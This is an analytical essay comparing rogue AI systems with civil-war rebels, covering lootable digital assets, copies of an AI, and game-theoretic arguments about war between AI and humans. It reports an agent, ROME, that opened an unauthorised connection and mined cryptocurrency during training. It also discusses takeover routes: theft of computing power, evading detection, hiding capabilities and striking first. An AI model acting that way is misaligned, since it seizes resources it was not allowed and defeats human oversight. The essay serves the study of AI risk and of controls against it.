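*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an AI agent that diverted computing resources without being told to. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba was training the agent, called ROME, by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to success. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training computers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error, but the times of the alerts matched moments when ROME was running its own code. ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by performing calculations.

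Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the episode to the theory of instrumental convergence, which fits it imperfectly. The theory predicts that an agent will take resources that help with its goal, but none of the tasks the team had set required mining, and the paper gives no evidence that the agent planned to spend the coins. A different explanation, from the podcast host Robert Wiblin, is that models overreach because developers reward them for solving problems by whatever means they can find. That would more easily explain why an agent takes extra computing power for its task than why it mines coins.

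*AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports that agents in simulated worlds produced and traded resources without economic instructions. But the designers had made energy scarce, and the agents needed it to keep running. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to scarcity when their survival depends on it, not that they would seek resources in an ordinary job.

### Which digital assets are lootable

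A natural resource is lootable if a small group can extract, carry and sell it. By analogy, these three tests also work for the assets an AI might want.

| Asset | Can a weak actor get it? | Can it move it? | Can it use or sell it without an official identity? | Closest rebel resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | Yes, by work or theft | Yes | Often | River-bed diamonds |
| Pay for online work | Yes, if the work is good enough | Only through a platform or bank | Seldom | Legal export crops |
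| Spare capacity on other people's computers | Sometimes, by breaking in | No | Yes, until the owner notices | Oil stolen from a pipeline |
| Rented computing time | Yes, with money | Yes, by changing hosts | From some hosts | Weapons from a dealer |
| A large data centre | No | No | No | A guarded oilfield |

Cryptocurrency comes closest to a lootable good. As Qu and colleagues explain, whoever holds the secret key to a digital wallet controls its money, and needs no bank account or passport. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) calls such money a pathway into the economy for agents. Mining also let ROME turn processors, which it could not carry away, into currency that it could. But cryptocurrency is easier to trace than diamonds, because most systems keep a permanent public record of every transfer.

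A large data centre fails all three tests. Like a deep mine, it needs engineers, spare parts and a lot of electricity, and its owner can cut off the power. An AI that could not seize a data centre might still extort money from the owner by threatening to disrupt it, as Colombia's ELN did with oil pipelines, but this would not give the AI control of the computers.

An agent that pays for access to one of the most capable models, such as Fable 5.2, can lose that access immediately, because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. Such an agent resembles a rebel group that depends on a foreign sponsor. To be independent, it would need its own copy of a model and machines powerful enough to run it.

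Sanctions on rebels worked best where a group had one product and one export route, as the Khmer Rouge did on the Thai border. An AI could earn money in many ways, but it would have to spend much of it on computing. This suggests that controlling who can rent powerful computers would work better than trying to block every source of income. Qu and colleagues recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated renting. They also argue that such controls can make self-supporting agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because an agent can move between companies and countries.

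### Why money alone may not give an AI control

The record of civil wars offers some reassurance about an AI that has money and little else. Resource income probably helped rebels survive, but no study has shown that it made them more likely to win. UNITA lost despite its diamonds, and the rebels who took a capital by force had the support of foreign armies. By analogy, an AI that earns its own money might be very hard to get rid of and still be far from controlling a country.

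The inference depends on weak evidence about victory. It also doesn't cover an AI that gains a powerful ally. A government or company might shelter an AI in return for its services, much as Rwanda is accused of backing M23 in return for minerals. If the comparison with rebels holds, such a backer would make an AI more dangerous than a large balance in a digital wallet would.

Simon Goldstein's 2025 philosophy article *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* directly compares AI systems with insurgents. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might fight a civil war inside an existing state, possibly as guerrillas too poorly coordinated to form a government but still able to disrupt one. He is most concerned about weak states, where a successful revolt could create a state run by AI. He proposes that other countries commit in advance to intervening.

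Zaire supports his concern about weak states, and Sierra Leone supports his remedy, since outsiders there repeatedly stopped rebels whom the national army could not. But weak states have few large data centres, so an AI that took over a poor country would gain little of the computing power it would need to grow, though it would gain territory and legal recognition, which could be valuable.

### If the AI improves while it waits

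Rebels gain little from simply lasting longer, since their yearly odds of victory tend to fall as a war goes on. An AI that merely survived, however, might become strong enough to win later, because AI systems have been improving fast. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

A rogue AI's chance of winning depends on whether it improves faster than its opponents, who would have AI systems too. The contest success function used for rebels and governments can illustrate this. Suppose a rogue AI starts with a strength of 10 against its opponents' 100, an advantage in strength counts heavily (m = 2), and its opponents grow 50% stronger each year.

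| Years survived | Rogue AI doubles in strength each year | Rogue AI also grows 50% a year | Rogue AI does not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 15% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 76% | 1% | 0.0003% |

Survival is very valuable in the first case and nearly worthless in the third. In the first case, the AI has to train better versions of itself, and training the best models takes large data centres that it cannot easily loot. It could also switch to newer models that developers publish, but its opponents could use those too. Qu and colleagues add that agents still struggle to modify themselves without losing abilities they already had.

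*The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that competition among copies of an AI might improve them without a large training run. But it would favour copies that earn money and avoid detection. Those abilities resemble a rebel group's power to resist, and would not necessarily give the AI the power to target the state.

A breakthrough that made training much cheaper would weaken this answer, as would the theft of enough computing power to train on. The evidence from civil wars is therefore reassuring only if data centres stay well guarded.

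### Copies instead of recruits

Money can damage a rebel army by attracting recruits who care mainly about pay. Copies of an AI would not have to be recruited, and if they all had the same goal, none would have a reason to desert for a better offer. Goldstein notes that identical agents could act together, and suggests using many different kinds of AI system to make this harder.

However, each copy uses computing power, which costs money, so an AI that cannot pay its bills loses copies just as a bankrupt rebel group loses fighters. Copies may also share weaknesses. If each of ten copies has an independent 20% chance of being found in a month, the chance that all ten are found that month is about one in ten million. If one detection method works on all of them, that chance could be close to 20%.

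The copies might not keep working toward a common purpose either. Qu and colleagues describe two ways the copies could hold money, which resemble the two kinds of rebel income Lidow found in Liberia. If all copies use one wallet, whoever controls it can direct them, but losing it would stop them all. If each copy keeps its own earnings, the group is harder to destroy, but nothing obliges a rich copy to support a common plan. Over time, copies that spend their income on making more copies would outnumber those that spend it on a distant goal.

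An AI without robots would also need people for physical work. At least one website already lets AI agents hire humans for such tasks. These workers would expect pay and could take a better offer or go to the police, so the AI would face the same problem as rebel groups whose recruits join for the money.

### Goals short of taking power

Like most separatists and smugglers, an AI might not want to take over a state. If it wants to keep running and pursue some project of its own, surviving is enough for it to succeed, so the evidence that money helps rebels survive is a reason for concern.

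The weak link between money and victory in civil wars suggests that an AI with an income may fail to take power, but that is no reason to expect it to avoid fraud, sabotage or other damage along the way. The FARC never took power, yet its long war did great harm. An AI could also gain influence without fighting, if people came to depend on its services and let it make more of their decisions.

Distance protects both remote rebels and the capital they would have to attack, but Goldstein points out that it has no obvious equivalent in a conflict with AI. An attack over the internet does not weaken with distance, so the capital loses some of its protection and the AI loses a refuge. In the earlier example, distance gave a group with a strength of 10 a 39% chance of holding its remote base. Without that protection, its chance is 1%. Foreign jurisdictions and hidden servers could give an AI some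 of the shelter that mountains give guerrillas, but only where governments fail to cooperate.

### Would the commitment problem carry over?

Goldstein asks why AI systems and humans would fight when both could gain from a deal. Suppose they dispute a pot of resources, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the pot. Each side can then expect 40% of the original pot from fighting, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

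He argues that this could fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each believes its own chance is 70%, each expects 56% from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Such errors seem likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and no earlier war would offer a guide. But Powell, whose theory Goldstein applies, argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that poor information often explains long conflicts badly. Fearon had the same doubt about civil wars.

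Goldstein's second argument is that the balance of power would shift as AI improves. Suppose the two sides divide a pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. A war now would destroy 20% of both pots and give the winner the rest. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now but would have a 90% chance later.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, they can get at most 1.28, which is all of the first pot and 28% of the second, because by then the AI could expect 72% of the second pot from a war. The AI would like to promise them more, but nothing would make it keep the promise. If its chances rose only from 20% to 80%, humans could expect 1.28 from fighting and up to 1.36 from waiting, so peace would be possible. This is why Goldstein recommends limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

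The commitment problem therefore carries over, with the roles reversed. In Fearon's model of civil war, the government recovers its strength and takes back what it gave the rebels. Here the AI grows stronger, so humans have a reason to strike early. An AI that expects this has a reason to hide its abilities or strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game of this kind that can end in peace or violence, depending on what each side expects of the other.

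An independent income would probably make a deal between an AI and humans harder to reach. As with rebels who tax coca, it raises what the AI could get without a deal and therefore what it would demand. The AI could also use the income to buy computing power, which would speed up the shift in power that humans fear. Some possible terms would also make a deal harder, since an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes easier to betray, much as the FARC did when it gave up its weapons.

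Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they gain from trade and have more to lose from war. In Aceh, rebels accepted a share of gas revenue only when the deal came with foreign monitors and a way into politics. Legal rights for AI would likewise depend on an enforcer both sides trusted, and it is hard to say who that would be.

His third argument is that the two sides would struggle to limit a war once it began. Human armies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no territory or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. This is plausible, but governments and rebels, who are also often very unequal, still reach tacit arrangements when both profit, as in Burma's ceasefires.

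Goldstein confines his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. In the online discussion of *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, his introduction to the article, one objection is that learning to negotiate with humans would be only a small part of what an ant needs to survive. Goldstein accepts that bargaining models do not apply when one side is vastly stronger. Civil wars are no better a guide to that case, since even the most successful rebels were humans fighting other humans.
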